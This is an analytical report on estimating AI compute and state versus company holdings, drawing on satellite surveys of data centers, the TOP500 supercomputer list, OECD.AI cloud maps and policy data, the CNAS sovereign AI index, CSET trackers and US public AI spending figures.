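The researchers also have to identify the type of cooling. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, so the model gave 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Having several sources helps catch such mistakes. For Abilene, Epoch had six estimates, from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and settled on 147.

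### Where images contradicted the paperwork

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of two sites with what companies and officials had put on record. The analyst who wrote it had worked on Epoch's database, so it is not a fully independent check on Epoch's methods.

The first site is a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its builder, Khazna, announced in October 2024 that work had begun, and a satellite image from the day before confirms this. On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the "steel structures" were complete. An image from April 3 shows that the builders had not finished the foundations, and the steel frame still looked incomplete in August, though Khazna may have meant something else by the phrase. In October 2024 the company had also promised to have the center running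 by the third quarter of 2025, but by April 2025 it was giving December 2026 for the first phase alone.

At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, photographs taken from an airplane in spring 2025 showed 35 gas turbines, but officials had offered permits for only 15 temporary ones. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines. In July it received approval for 15 permanent ones, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

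Colossus also shows how broad an estimate from images can be. Epoch's cooling calculations gave a range of about 200 to 500 megawatts, while the published figure was 300. The analyst got closer by looking at the substations. The local utility had said one would supply 150 megawatts, and another looked about the same size, so its capacity was probably similar. The utility's later statements broadly supported this.

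Lists that rely on announcements, as the older list of clusters mostly did, can count a data center before it opens. A list that used Khazna's first date for Ajman would have counted the center more than a year too early. This problem should affect the 80% figure less, because the researchers left out planned machines. They expect most of their opening dates to be a few weeks or months late, since owners often wait before announcing a machine.

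### What the satellite survey misses

The survey covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute in early December 2026, a much larger share than the old list did. Epoch got this figure by comparing the compute at the surveyed sites with the total from its chip sales data, so errors in either affect the result. Even at the top of the estimated range, 79%, the survey would miss about a fifth of the total.

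Many of the missing chips are probably in small sites. Epoch prioritizes the largest data centers, and it says the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of compute. Small data centers can also occupy ordinary commercial buildings with no distinctive equipment outside. Some large ones are hard to assess too. Amazon's standard design, which can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips in one building, has no obvious external fans. Outside the United States, there may be no public permits to provide the missing information.

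These gaps affect governments more than companies. The US government's Frontier supercomputer needs about 40 megawatts and opened before 2024, so it falls outside the survey's main focus on both size and date. The older list probably covered public machines better than private ones, and the newer database probably does the opposite. Updating the 80% figure by adding up the database's sites by owner would overstate the companies' share. That share could come out close to 100% simply because government machines are too small or too old to be included.

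Users are even harder to identify. Epoch AI records who owns the chips at each site and who uses them, but satellite images cannot show the users, and rental agreements are often secret. Even when Epoch knows the main customer, it may not know how much of the site that customer uses.

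## The TOP500 list of supercomputers

The TOP500 list tends to miss company machines, while satellite surveys tend to miss government ones. In the June 2026 top ten (TOP500, 2026), seven machines belonged to public laboratories and computing centers. The other three belonged to companies and had 16% of the ten's combined speed. Yet companies owned 80% of the computing power in Epoch's old list of AI clusters. Much of this difference comes from who submits machines to the TOP500 and which test is used to rank them.

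### How a machine gets on the list

The list covers only systems "known to us", as TOP500's editors put it. They rely mainly on owners and manufacturers to submit machines voluntarily. The editors ask for each machine's location, number of processors, year of installation and type of customer, and check a random sample by contacting the sites directly. They reject machines built mainly to rank highly and machines that can't solve a range of scientific problems.

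The Linpack test requires a machine to solve a very large set of linear equations. For *n* equations with *n* unknowns, the prescribed method takes about 2/3 × *n*³ operations, so

Linpack speed = (2/3 × *n*³) ÷ running time

The operator chooses *n*, the number of equations. LineShine, the Chinese machine in first place, solved 37.6 million equations, which takes about 3.56 × 10^22 operations. It scored 2.198 exaflop/s (2.198 × 10^18 operations per second), so the run lasted about four and a half hours.

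The TOP500 list assigns each machine to the country where it is located, regardless of who owns it. In the June data from Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026), a machine in Buffalo, New York, counts as American although it belongs to Core42, an Abu Dhabi company.

The sector label is less reliable. WikiChip Fuse's *TOP500 50th List Anniversary* gives six categories: industry, research, academic, government, vendor and classified. El Capitan, which the US government uses to maintain its nuclear weapons, is labeled "Research", as are the Energy Department's Frontier and Aurora. Finland's LUMI and Italy's Leonardo come from the same European program, but LUMI is labeled "Research" and Leonardo "Academic". The cloud companies Core42 and Nebius are labeled "Others".

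Counting only machines labeled "Government" would therefore greatly undercount the state's machines, which have to be identified from their owners' names. Buntz (2024), in *An overview of the late 2024 supercomputing landscape in 6 charts*, reports that the "Government" label covered 7.1% of the machines on the November 2024 list, compared with 48.6% for industry and 36.5% for research.

### Why AI arithmetic changes the order

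Linpack requires 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits of each number. Scientific simulations often need this precision because they repeat a calculation millions of times and small rounding errors can build up. AI training can use much less precise numbers, with 16 or even eight bits. The circuits for these numbers are smaller, so an AI chip can fit many more of them.

The TOP500's editors also publish results for a mixed-precision test called HPL-MxP. The machine solves the equations mostly in low precision, then refines the answer to 64-bit accuracy. The table uses the June results in TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), with the gain calculated from each machine's current Linpack score.

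| Machine | Country | Linpack (exaflop/s) | Mixed precision (exaflop/s) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | United States | 1.809 | 16.7 | 9.2-fold |
| Aurora | United States | 1.012 | 11.6 | 11.5-fold |
| Frontier | United States | 1.353 | 11.4 | 8.4-fold |
| LineShine | China | 2.198 | 7.92 | 3.6-fold |
| JUPITER Booster | Germany | 1.000 | 7.92 | 7.9-fold |
| CHIE-4 (SoftBank) | Japan | 0.135 | 3.3 | 24.4-fold |

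LineShine is more than 20% faster than El Capitan on Linpack but less than half as fast in mixed precision. The two measures differ even more when LineShine is compared with CHIE-4, which the Japanese company SoftBank built from Nvidia's B200 AI chips. LineShine is 16 times as fast on Linpack but only 2.4 times as fast in mixed precision.

The mixed-precision benchmark is closer to AI work than Linpack is, but it still tests equation solving and doesn't measure how well a machine trains a model. Few company machines have a score on it.

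### The LineShine case

LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, first appeared on the list on June 23, 2026, in first place. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) described it as a "previously unlisted system". It was the first Chinese machine to lead the list since 2017.

TechNode (2026) had already publicly described the machine in May, giving a speed of up to 1.54 exaflop/s and 20,480 nodes (the linked computers that make up the machine). The Linpack run was 43% faster than that but used about 11% more nodes (22,680), so the extra nodes explain only part of the difference.

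Work on LineShine's hardware began in 2023, according to *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* by Jack Dongarra, one of the TOP500's editors (Dongarra, 2026). The TOP500 list gives 2025 as the year of installation, so LineShine was in place for roughly six to 18 months before it appeared on the list. The November 2025 list had no Chinese machine in its top ten (TOP500, 2025).

LineShine uses ordinary processors of Chinese design, with built-in units for the matrix calculations common in AI, instead of separate AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* says that the center has not named the processor's designer, though one research firm attributes the processor to Huawei. It also mentions reports that LineShine's developers used no public money. If so, the state runs the machine but may not have paid for it. LineShine's chief designer,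 Lu Yutong, directs the national supercomputing centers in Shenzhen and Guangzhou, according to Sun Yat-sen University's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking*.

#### What it adds to China's AI compute

In H100 equivalents, LineShine's mixed-precision score comes to

7.92 × 10^18 ÷ (1.979 × 10^15) ≈ 4,000 H100e

This is a minimum, because benchmark runs fall short of peak speed. LineShine's run also used 16-bit arithmetic, which is slower than 8-bit. Dongarra gives the machine's 8-bit peak as 40.2 × 10^18 operations per second, which would be about 20,000 H100e. El Capitan has a similar gap between its mixed-precision score, equivalent to 8,400 H100e, and its chips' peak speed, equivalent to 44,000.

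The higher figure probably overstates LineShine's capacity for training. Its 8-bit arithmetic works on whole numbers, which suit running a finished model better than training a new one. Its 16-bit peak of 11 exaflop/s equals that of about 11,000 H100s.

Even 20,000 H100e would be only 0.1% of the roughly 20 million sold worldwide by the end of 2025. At 40% of its 16-bit peak, LineShine could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 26 days, but it would need more than three and a half years for a training run the size of xAI's Grok 4.

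Its known AI work is mostly scientific. Dongarra describes a weather model that uses AI for some of its physics, a search through 10 trillion possible drug compounds, and the training of models that predict how atoms interact. Those models have billions of parameters, while the largest language models have around a trillion.

LineShine is therefore good evidence that a leading state-run supercomputer can exist without being on the list, but weak evidence of hidden strength in AI. To train frontier models in secret, a state would need a different kind of machine or many more like LineShine.

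### When China stopped submitting

Sources disagree about when China withdrew from the list. insideHPC (2025) says 2017, Tom's Hardware says around 2021, and Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) says 2023. China can't have stopped all submissions in 2017, because TOP500 reported in November 2019 that China was extending its lead in the number of machines.

The best explanation is that China withdrew in stages, and had stopped submitting its fastest machines by 2021 and almost all others by 2023. According to Data Center Dynamics, China had secretly built the world's first exascale computer, one that reaches at least one exaflop/s, by 2021, and a second soon followed. The two machines, OceanLight and Tianhe-3, became known through scientific papers and never appeared on the list. In 2022 a Chinese scientist told the South China Morning Post that research institutions'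 submissions had "halted indefinitely". TechSpot counted one new Chinese system on the June 2023 list, and DigiTimes reported no new ones in November 2024.

The number of listed Chinese machines has fallen ever since. The table combines figures from TechSpot, TOP500, Data Center Dynamics, the Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026*, and Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking*.

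| List | Chinese machines | US machines |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 162 | 126 |
| June 2023 | 134 | 150 |
| November 2023 | 104 | 161 |
| November 2024 | 63 | 173 |
| June 2026 | 30 | 162 |
| November 2026 | 18 | 163 |

The minimum speed for the list keeps rising, so a country that submits nothing new gradually disappears from it, and China may not have shut down any of the missing machines. TOP500's *Government Agency (S)* lists a single machine, belonging to an unnamed agency in Beijing, which ranked 207th in November 2019, fell to 479th three years later and then dropped off the list. The entry also shows that a state body can appear without giving its name.

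Even when China submitted freely, its total was a poor measure of the state's computing power. WikiChip Fuse found that most of China's listed machines in 2017 were in the industry category.

China probably withdrew to avoid American attention. Dongarra said Chinese researchers told him they weren't allowed to submit, according to Tom's Hardware. insideHPC describes a common view that disclosure could have led to more trade sanctions, and notes that China's own top-100 list also omits the exascale systems. By 2026 China seems to have wanted recognition for its chip design. The analyst Addison Snell told Reuters he was surprised that China submitted LineShine, though not by the machine's speed.

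If OceanLight and Tianhe-3 each reach one exaflop/s, together they would add about a tenth to the list's total. Their absence affects the order at the top more than the total. In 2022 the American machine Frontier was first on the list, and Dongarra told Chik, in *No sign of China’s new supercomputers among world’s Top500*, that the missing Chinese machines altered the list's historical record. Two years later he said that China had faster machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supercomputing icon warns that China could have the world's fastest supercomputers*. El Capitan arrived later that year and probably put the United States ahead again, according to Data Center Dynamics.

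Some public machines in the United States are missing too. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* says that the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois boycotts the list, as China's national laboratories did at the time.

### The missing company machines

The newest list, from November 2026, has the same top ten as the June list. Only 27 machines are new, the fewest ever, and TOP500 notes that China reported no other big system. The fastest new machine is a South Korean public system in 12th place, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*.

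The combined speed of all 500 machines rose 31% in a year, from 14.99 to 19.57 exaflop/s. LineShine alone accounts for almost half of that increase. Over a similar period, the world's AI compute grew at least 2.6-fold. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* reported that the TOP500's editors think growth has moved to the hyperscalers' AI data centers. The editors' evidence includes Epoch AI's estimates, so it doesn't independently confirm those estimates.

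Most large cloud companies do not submit their machines to the list, according to Reuters. Microsoft is a partial exception. Its Eagle system ranks seventh and has about 14,400 H100 chips, judging by its listed core count. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta has more than 50 times as much AI compute as Eagle but is not in the top ten.

A company gains little from a high rank in scientific computing and would have to disclose details of its hardware, which is a more likely reason to skip the test than its cost. On 200,000 H100s, a run as long as LineShine's would use about $1.8 million of computing time at $2 per chip-hour. Preparation would add to the bill, but $1.8 million is small compared with the billions such a cluster costs.

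Jimmy Goodrich, a technology policy researcher at the University of California, told Reuters that LineShine "would not crack the top five" if the hyperscalers submitted. Reuters also cited the estimate in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that xAI's Colossus was already more powerful than El Capitan in 2025. That estimate compared 16-bit speeds, but Eagle's score allows a rough comparison on Linpack as well:

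1. Eagle reached 561 × 10^15 operations per second with 14,400 H100s, or about 39 × 10^12 per chip.
2. At that rate, the 200,000 chips that Colossus had in March 2025 would score 7.8 exaflop/s.
3. This is more than four times El Capitan's score and about 3.5 times LineShine's.

A cluster that large would probably run less efficiently than Eagle, but it would rank first even at half Eagle's efficiency. About 56,000 H100s would match LineShine.

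It is harder to say whether five company machines would beat LineShine. Google's TPUs, for example, have no hardware for 64-bit arithmetic, and the TOP500's rules forbid imitating it with integer operations, so a huge TPU cluster might have no valid Linpack score. Goodrich's claim is better supported if the ranking is by AI compute, since each of the four large company sites in Epoch's satellite data has at least 38 times as much as LineShine's 20,000 H100e.

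If each H100 ran Linpack as fast as those in Eagle do, about 500,000 of them would match the combined speed of all 500 listed machines. According to its chief executive, Nvidia had sold eight times that many H100s and H200s outside China by October 2025.

### What the list can still support

The list greatly overstates the state's role in AI. The seven public machines in the top ten alone provide 42% of the TOP500's total speed, while public bodies owned at most 20% of the computing power in Epoch's list of AI clusters. Adding the two missing Chinese exascale machines would raise the state's share of the TOP500, but the companies' AI clusters would lower it much more if they were included.

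The TOP500 is probably the best of the five sources for public science machines that their owners have declared. It gives a measured speed, a named site and often the power consumption, whereas Epoch often has to work from chip counts and rated speeds. Coverage is especially good in Europe, where the list includes every operational machine of the joint supercomputing program, according to the Institute of Physics Belgrade.

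## Cloud maps and government reporting at OECD.AI

The TOP500 depends on owners to submit their machines. OECD.AI's policy database depends on governments to describe their own policies, and its map of AI chips for rent depends on cloud companies' catalogs.

The OECD began mapping chips because the data were poor. The OECD's 2023 paper *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* found that no country had data on its national AI compute capacity. For scientific supercomputers, the OECD relied on the TOP500 list, where China had 32% of the machines and the United States had 25%. Those shares match the November 2022 list, and most of China's machines have since dropped off the list.

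### What "public cloud" means

A public cloud rents computing to anyone who pays. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) explains that "public" is meant as in "public house", the British pub, not as in "public sector". A pub is open to the public but privately owned, and companies likewise own nearly all the chips in public clouds. In counts of supercomputers, "public" instead means that a government or university owns the machine. Adding the two kinds together would wrongly count Amazon's and Alibaba's data centers as government capacity.

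*The geography of AI compute*, an OECD paper, distinguishes three kinds of provider: government-funded facilities, companies' private clusters and public clouds. The OECD maps only public clouds, partly because they are easier to measure. That suits its purpose, since small firms, universities and public agencies can all rent from them. But the map leaves out government-funded facilities and private clusters.

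### How the OECD counts

In October 2023, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins ran a pilot using the websites and customer menus of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. They listed each company's cloud regions. A region is a group of linked data centers in one area, and customers have to choose a region when they rent. For each region, they recorded whether it offered any of five Nvidia chips, including the V100 (launched in 2017), the A100 (2020) and the H100. They left out custom chips such as Google's TPUs.

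Two years later, the OECD published the method as a working paper, *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence* (2025), by the same three researchers and two others. It covers nine providers, which together receive over 70% of the world's spending on public cloud. That spending includes every kind of cloud service, so the figure doesn't show what share of AI chips the method covers.

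The version now on OECD.AI is automated and more detailed. The OECD describes these steps:

1. A program queries the public interfaces of seven providers: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Exoscale, Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba.
2. It retrieves each provider's "availability zones". A region contains one or more zones, and a zone may contain several data centers.
3. It lists the machines that customers can rent in each zone and the chips inside them.
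4. The OECD sorts the chips into four tiers. Tier 1 chips can train models, Tier 2 chips can adapt finished models, Tier 3 chips can only run them, and Tier 4 chips are unsuitable for AI.
5. Each zone gets the tier of its best chip.

The last step discards a lot of information. Tier 1 includes both the A100 and the B300, an Nvidia chip two generations newer, so a zone with a few A100s ranks the same as one with 50,000 B300s.

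The map's totals also depend on which providers it covers. The OECD plans to add Oracle, CoreWeave and Huawei. Until it does, the map can't include the Abilene site in Texas, where Oracle has about a million H100 equivalents. Huawei was in the pilot, so its absence could lower China's total even if nothing there has changed. The OECD advises caution when comparing different versions of the data.

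### Results by country

The pilot found 187 regions in 39 countries. Of these, 101 regions in 30 countries offered at least one of the five Nvidia chips. The table shows some of the results.

| Country | All regions | With any of the five chips | With A100s | With H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 36 | 27 | 9 | 0 |
| United States | 27 | 22 | 18 | 8 |
| Singapore | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Netherlands | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
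| Israel | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Finland | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

China has more cloud regions with at least one of the chips than the United States (27 to 22), but fewer with A100s (nine to 18) and none with H100s. US export controls are the obvious reason. Epoch AI's sales data, which count chips instead of regions, put buyers in China at only about 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

The researchers tried to find out how many chips each region had. They interviewed ten experts, three of them from large cloud companies, and none could or would give a number. Some regions have so few chips that only a limited number of customers can use them. The experts generally agreed that American regions had more chips of any given type than regions elsewhere, so including quantities in the count would probably show a larger American lead.

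The OECD also publishes the share of each country's zones that reach each tier, and a small country can score very high on that measure. In the pilot, Israel scored 100% because its only region had suitable chips, while 81% of America's regions did.

The map omits state-owned supercomputers such as El Capitan and LUMI, which European governments built together in Finland. Finland's only cloud region had none of the five chips, so the researchers placed the country in what they call the "Compute Desert", even though LUMI has 11,912 AMD chips. The map also omits the separate cloud regions that companies run for classified work, which don't appear in public catalogs.

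A region's location is also a poor guide to who controls or uses it. A Microsoft region in Ireland counts as Irish, but under a 2018 law American police can demand data from Microsoft wherever the company stores it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centers outside the United States, notes that the host country, the operator's home country and the users' countries may all claim authority over the same site. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, in *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), therefore look separately at where the data centers are, which country's companies own them and which country's companies supply the chips. They find that a country can do well on one measure and badly on another. As for users, the pilot's experts said developers abroad could usually send training work to American regions with little loss of performance.

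Of the four senses of holding, the map covers hosting and, loosely, access. A ministry can use it to check whether it could rent advanced chips inside its own country, but the map doesn't show whether any ministry does. Because the map excludes state-owned machines by design, correcting for gaps in coverage would not produce a ratio of firms' computing power to states'.

The OECD acknowledges most of these limits. It says the data show whether a chip is available but not how many there are, and it wants to add estimates of energy use and data center capacity. Those would help more than a longer list of providers, since a site's power gives a rough idea of its compute. The OECD.AI Index, its main new product of 2026, doesn't fill the gap. Published in February, it combines 28 indicators of how well countries follow the OECD's recommendations on AI (OECD, 2026). According to the paper's foreword,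 the index covers only OECD members, which excludes China, and uses estimates to fill in missing values.

Better data may have to come from mandatory reporting. Norway now requires data center operators to register with the government and give basic details of their capabilities and workloads.

### What governments report about themselves

The policy database is older than the map. Since 2019, governments have appointed "national contact points", who fill in an online survey. The questions listed in OECD's *Guidance to National Contact Points* (2023) cover which bodies coordinate AI policy, how the government is carrying out the OECD's recommendations and what it is doing about ethical problems. Follow-up questions cover budgets, private funding and evaluation. No listed question is about how many chips or models the government has, and a contact point who can't answer a mandatory question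 may leave it blank.

The database had just over 800 initiatives in early 2023. When the OECD relaunched it as the Policy Navigator in July 2025, it had more than 1,300, from over 80 jurisdictions and international organizations, many of them not OECD members. The country list in the OECD's *National AI policies & strategies* at the end of 2024 included China but not Russia.

China's entries are sparse and old. Three initiatives on its page in the OECD's *GAIIN*, another name for the Navigator, started in 2016, 2017 and 2021. A fourth, *Guidelines for Building New Generation AI Standard System*, ran from 2020 to 2023, although a contact point added its entry on July 9, 2025 and an OECD analyst updated it the next day. The 2025 dates probably show when someone moved the entry to the relaunched site.

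Other countries' entries may also be out of date. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) used the newest version of each national strategy its author found in the database in January 2025. Those for India, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States all dated from 2018 or 2019. The author may have chosen older documents, but users of the database have reason to check an entry's start date as well as the date of its last update.

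OECD analysts can correct entries, and the Navigator shows who changed each one and when. This gives some protection against errors but isn't an audit. Susan Aaronson of George Washington University came closer to an audit in 2023, when she examined 814 initiatives from 62 countries. According to the university's *Analysis finds most countries are failing to report*, governments had evaluated fewer than 1% of them. Some descriptions didn't match what governments said on their own websites, some links were dead, and in some cases Aaronson found no evidence that the government had done anything.

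Even an accurate entry shows only that a policy exists. A government with thirty strategies and no computers would appear more active than one with a single secret data center, because the second government would have no reason to report it.

### The CNAS index of sovereign AI projects

A list of projects should come closer to measuring what states hold. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, tracks government-backed projects to build domestic AI infrastructure, models or datasets. Its *The Rise of Sovereign AI* counts 185 projects as of June 2026, of which 59% involve infrastructure and 32% involve models. An accompanying article, *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), gives 184 projects in 67 countries.

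*Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by one of the index's authors, reports that the first release, in April, had 139 projects. CNAS dates only 41 projects to the first half of 2026, so at least four of the 45 added since the first release must be older projects that it had missed.

*Sovereign AI Index* (CNAS, 2026) requires a project to have a formal document, such as a law, contract or agreement, and a material contribution from the state, such as money, land, a tax credit or an investment by a state-owned company. These rules are stricter than Nvidia's use of "sovereign AI" as a sales term, but they don't require the state to own anything. If an infrastructure project's budget is disclosed, the state's contribution must be at least $2 million, enough to buy 60 to 80 H100s at 2024 prices. Otherwise, CNAS judges the contribution from evidence such as the amount of hardware.

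Four entries show how much the projects differ. The H100e figures are calculated from the chips listed, assuming that the Blackwell chips in Abu Dhabi are B200s.

| Project | The state's part | Who runs or built it | AI hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adastra2, France | A public agency owns it | A public computing center | 112 AMD chips (about 110 H100e) |
| Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud | A government department sponsors it | Oracle | Over 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (about 9,000 H100e) |
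| A.X K1, a South Korean language model | Grants | SK Telecom and partners | Up to 1,536 Nvidia H200s (about 1,500 H100e) |
| 1HealthAI, Spain | National, regional and EU funding | A public computing center | Not specified; still in development |

France clearly owns Adastra2, but El Capitan has about 400 times as much AI compute. The Abu Dhabi project is much larger and has a listed budget of $3.54 billion. Even at $50,000 each, 4,000 chips would cost $200 million, or 6% of the budget, so the budget must cover much more than chips. Oracle operates the cloud, which makes the government at least partly a customer.

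In South Korea, SK Telecom bought the chips itself. It also released A.X K1 for anyone to download, so the government's grants did not buy it exclusive use. The model uses 33 billion parameters for each token and learned from about 10 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × (33 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) ≈ 2 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a fifth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. According to CNAS, all the "sovereign" models that countries have trained from scratch are far behind the frontier. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for China's Kimi K3.

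The Spanish project counts as one of the 185 although its supercomputer doesn't exist yet. CNAS records whether a project is announced, in procurement, in development or operational, and warns that announced projects may never be completed. Its investment totals include projects at all these stages, so they combine statements of intent with money already spent. CNAS reports that the United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of disclosed investment, but that share partly reflects promises rather than spending.

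More than three-fifths of the projects have a named foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company, so about half of all projects depend on an American company in some way. Buying Nvidia chips creates a weaker dependence than renting from Oracle, because a supplier can't easily take back chips it has sold.

The index also excludes the United States and China, facilities from before December 2022 that have had no new investment in AI, and contracts for ready-made commercial AI, so an agency that gives every employee a subscription to Claude would not appear. The number of projects could therefore overstate or understate states' AI capability.

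CNAS also relies partly on the other sources. It uses the TOP500 and Epoch's data to check claims about projects. Its opening figure, that 90% of the computing power for frontier AI is in the United States and China, comes from Epoch's old list of clusters, which covered only a small part of the world's capacity.

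## Papers, patents, contracts and public spending: CSET and the AI Index

The CNAS index excludes ordinary purchases of commercial AI, but some appear in governments' procurement records. These records usually name the buyer and the seller, so unlike most counts of machines and models, they can show who supplies a state with AI. CSET studies these records along with research papers and patents, and the AI Index uses the procurement records to estimate public spending on AI.

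### CSET's country and company trackers

CSET publishes much of its data through the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), its collection of online tools. One tracks AI activity by country. Another, the *Private-sector AI-Related Activity Tracker* (PARAT), covered 691 companies. CSET closed PARAT on May 11, 2026, to focus on other tools, as ETO's *Saying goodbye to ORCA and PARAT* explains. PARAT's data are still available to download but were last updated in October 2025.

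| Evidence | How CSET assigns it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | To every country and company where an author works | Unpublished research and many Chinese journals |
| Patents | To the country where the inventor first filed | Delays of several years |
| Investment (country tracker only) | To the country of the company that received it | All companies listed on a stock exchange |
| Staff (company tracker only) | To the employer on a person's LinkedIn profile | Countries that block LinkedIn, such as China and Russia |

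The papers come from CSET's Merged Academic Corpus, a private database of more than 280 million articles. ETO's *Documentation* for the corpus lists five sources, including Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and the preprint site arXiv. Authors on arXiv tag their papers by subject, and the site's editors correct the tags. CSET trained a model on the titles and abstracts of these tagged papers, then used it to find AI papers in the rest of the corpus.

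Dunham, Melot and Murdick (2020) tested an earlier version and reported F1 scores between 0.75 and 0.86 for subfields of AI. An F1 score combines precision, the share of flagged papers that belong, with recall, the share of relevant papers that the model finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

ETO reports a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8% for a separate model that looks for papers on AI safety. More than a quarter of the papers it flags aren't about AI safety, and it misses about a fifth of all AI safety papers. But the total would be only about 9% too high (79.8 ÷ 73.1 ≈ 1.09), because the two errors mostly cancel.

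Totals can therefore be more reliable than the classification of any single paper. Comparisons between countries also work if CSET's AI model makes similar errors for each country. That is doubtful for China, because the model can only classify papers with an English title or abstract.

Matching papers to organizations is difficult because authors write the same employer's name in many ways. In the corpus, Google Research and Google Cloud Services can appear as separate organizations. For the company tracker, CSET's staff compiled each company's aliases and identification codes and grouped most large subsidiaries with their parent companies. A paper with two authors from Microsoft and one from Pfizer counts once for each company.

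CSET finds AI patents by searching for keywords and the category codes that patent offices assign. ETO's *Country AI Activity Metrics* describes more than 360,000 AI patent families from 52 patent offices. A family is a group of patent documents about one invention, so an invention filed in five countries counts once. Each family is assigned to the country where the inventor first filed, which may not be where the inventor works. About half of the patent applications filed in the United States come from abroad.

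The investment figures have a larger gap, because they cover only money that investors put into privately held AI companies, such as venture capital. ETO's *Documentation* for the country tracker says that they exclude all investment in listed companies. They therefore leave out AI spending by Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, which own most of the world's AI chips. The tracker has no matching measure of government spending, so it can't provide a ratio of private to public spending.

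### Papers and patents as evidence of capability

Papers and patents are evidence that an organization does research, but not that it owns, hosts, uses or has access to advanced AI. For example, an agency that buys access to the best model on the market may publish nothing about it.

In a December 2024 version of the company tracker, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and IBM ranked highest, apparently by number of AI papers over ten years, followed by Tencent, Huawei and Alibaba. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was in the top six, although both were among the leading developers of models. They are younger and smaller than those six, so they had less time and fewer researchers to produce papers.

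Papers also become a weaker guide as companies publish less. A developer that stops describing its methods will appear less active even if its models improve. ETO's *Documentation* for the company data acknowledges that companies don't always publish their research or patent their inventions. The leading developers' growing secrecy about training suggests that the gap between their work and the public record of it is widening.

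Patents take longer to appear. The tracker measures recent growth over the last three years for which its patent data are complete, and ETO says these years are typically three to six years in the past. In the final version of the data, from October 2025, "recent" patent growth would therefore mostly describe 2019 to 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of that period.

Unlike Epoch AI's documented categories for models, CSET's corpus can identify some state research directly, because it sorts authors' organizations into education, companies, nonprofits and government. It gives no type to organizations missing from a public registry of research institutions. A public university counts as education, and a state-owned manufacturer would presumably count as a company, so the government category covers only part of the state. The corpus also omits secret research.

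The company tracker also sorts patents by purpose, including military uses and computing in government. These categories describe what an invention could do, but a military patent may never lead to a sale. Only a contract or spending record is evidence that a government paid for something.

### The AI Index's spending comparison

Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index, finds that the United States awarded about $20.4 billion in AI-related contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024. It calls this public investment "modest" compared with US private investment in AI, which was $285.9 billion in 2025 alone, or 14 times as much.

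Stanford HAI calculates the public total by adding up obligations, the money that agencies have legally committed to pay. It counts an award only from when AI-related work first appears in it. If an agency added AI to an eight-year software contract in the sixth year, the first five years of payments would not count. Stanford HAI also adjusts for money that agencies commit and soon withdraw. The method reduces the risk of counting old computer contracts as AI spending, but it misses AI work that isn't described as AI in the records.

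Most of the $20.4 billion did not buy AI systems for the government:

| Type of award, 2013–24 | Number | Total | Median award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | 22,364 | $15.9 billion | $304,000 |
| Contracts | 3,347 | $3.9 billion | $150,000 |
| Other Transaction Agreements | 185 | $0.65 billion | $1 million |

Other Transaction Agreements are flexible deals outside the normal contracting rules, often for prototypes. Grants, which mainly support research, make up 78% of the total. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services provided 42% of the grant money and the National Science Foundation 38%. A grant to a university can advance AI without giving the government a system it can use. Contracts and Other Transaction Agreements are closer to government purchases and total less than $4.6 billion over the twelve years.

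The comparison also sets twelve years of public awards against one year of private investment. The gap is wider when each side covers a single year: public awards came to $5.9 billion in 2024, and private investment in 2025 was 49 times that amount. These figures are still a year apart, but that matters much less than adding up twelve years on one side.

The two sums also measure different things. Private investment is mainly money that investors put into AI companies, which may spend it over several years on staff, rented chips or ordinary expenses. Government contracts pay for goods and services, often from these same companies. The closest comparisons would be between private and public investment in AI companies, and between government contracts and business spending on AI products.

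#### How much the definition changes

Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* (2026) found 1,743 new federal contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description. The Defense Department had 1,319 of them, with a potential value of $90.7 billion, according to IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026* (2026). That was 98.9% of the potential value of all 1,743 contracts, which was therefore about $91.7 billion.

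Potential value is the most the government could pay if it used every option in a contract. It is not a budget or a record of spending. The average is about $69 million for the defense contracts and $1.2 million for the contracts in the AI Index. A few very large umbrella agreements probably explain much of the difference, since an agency can sign one with a high ceiling and order little under it.

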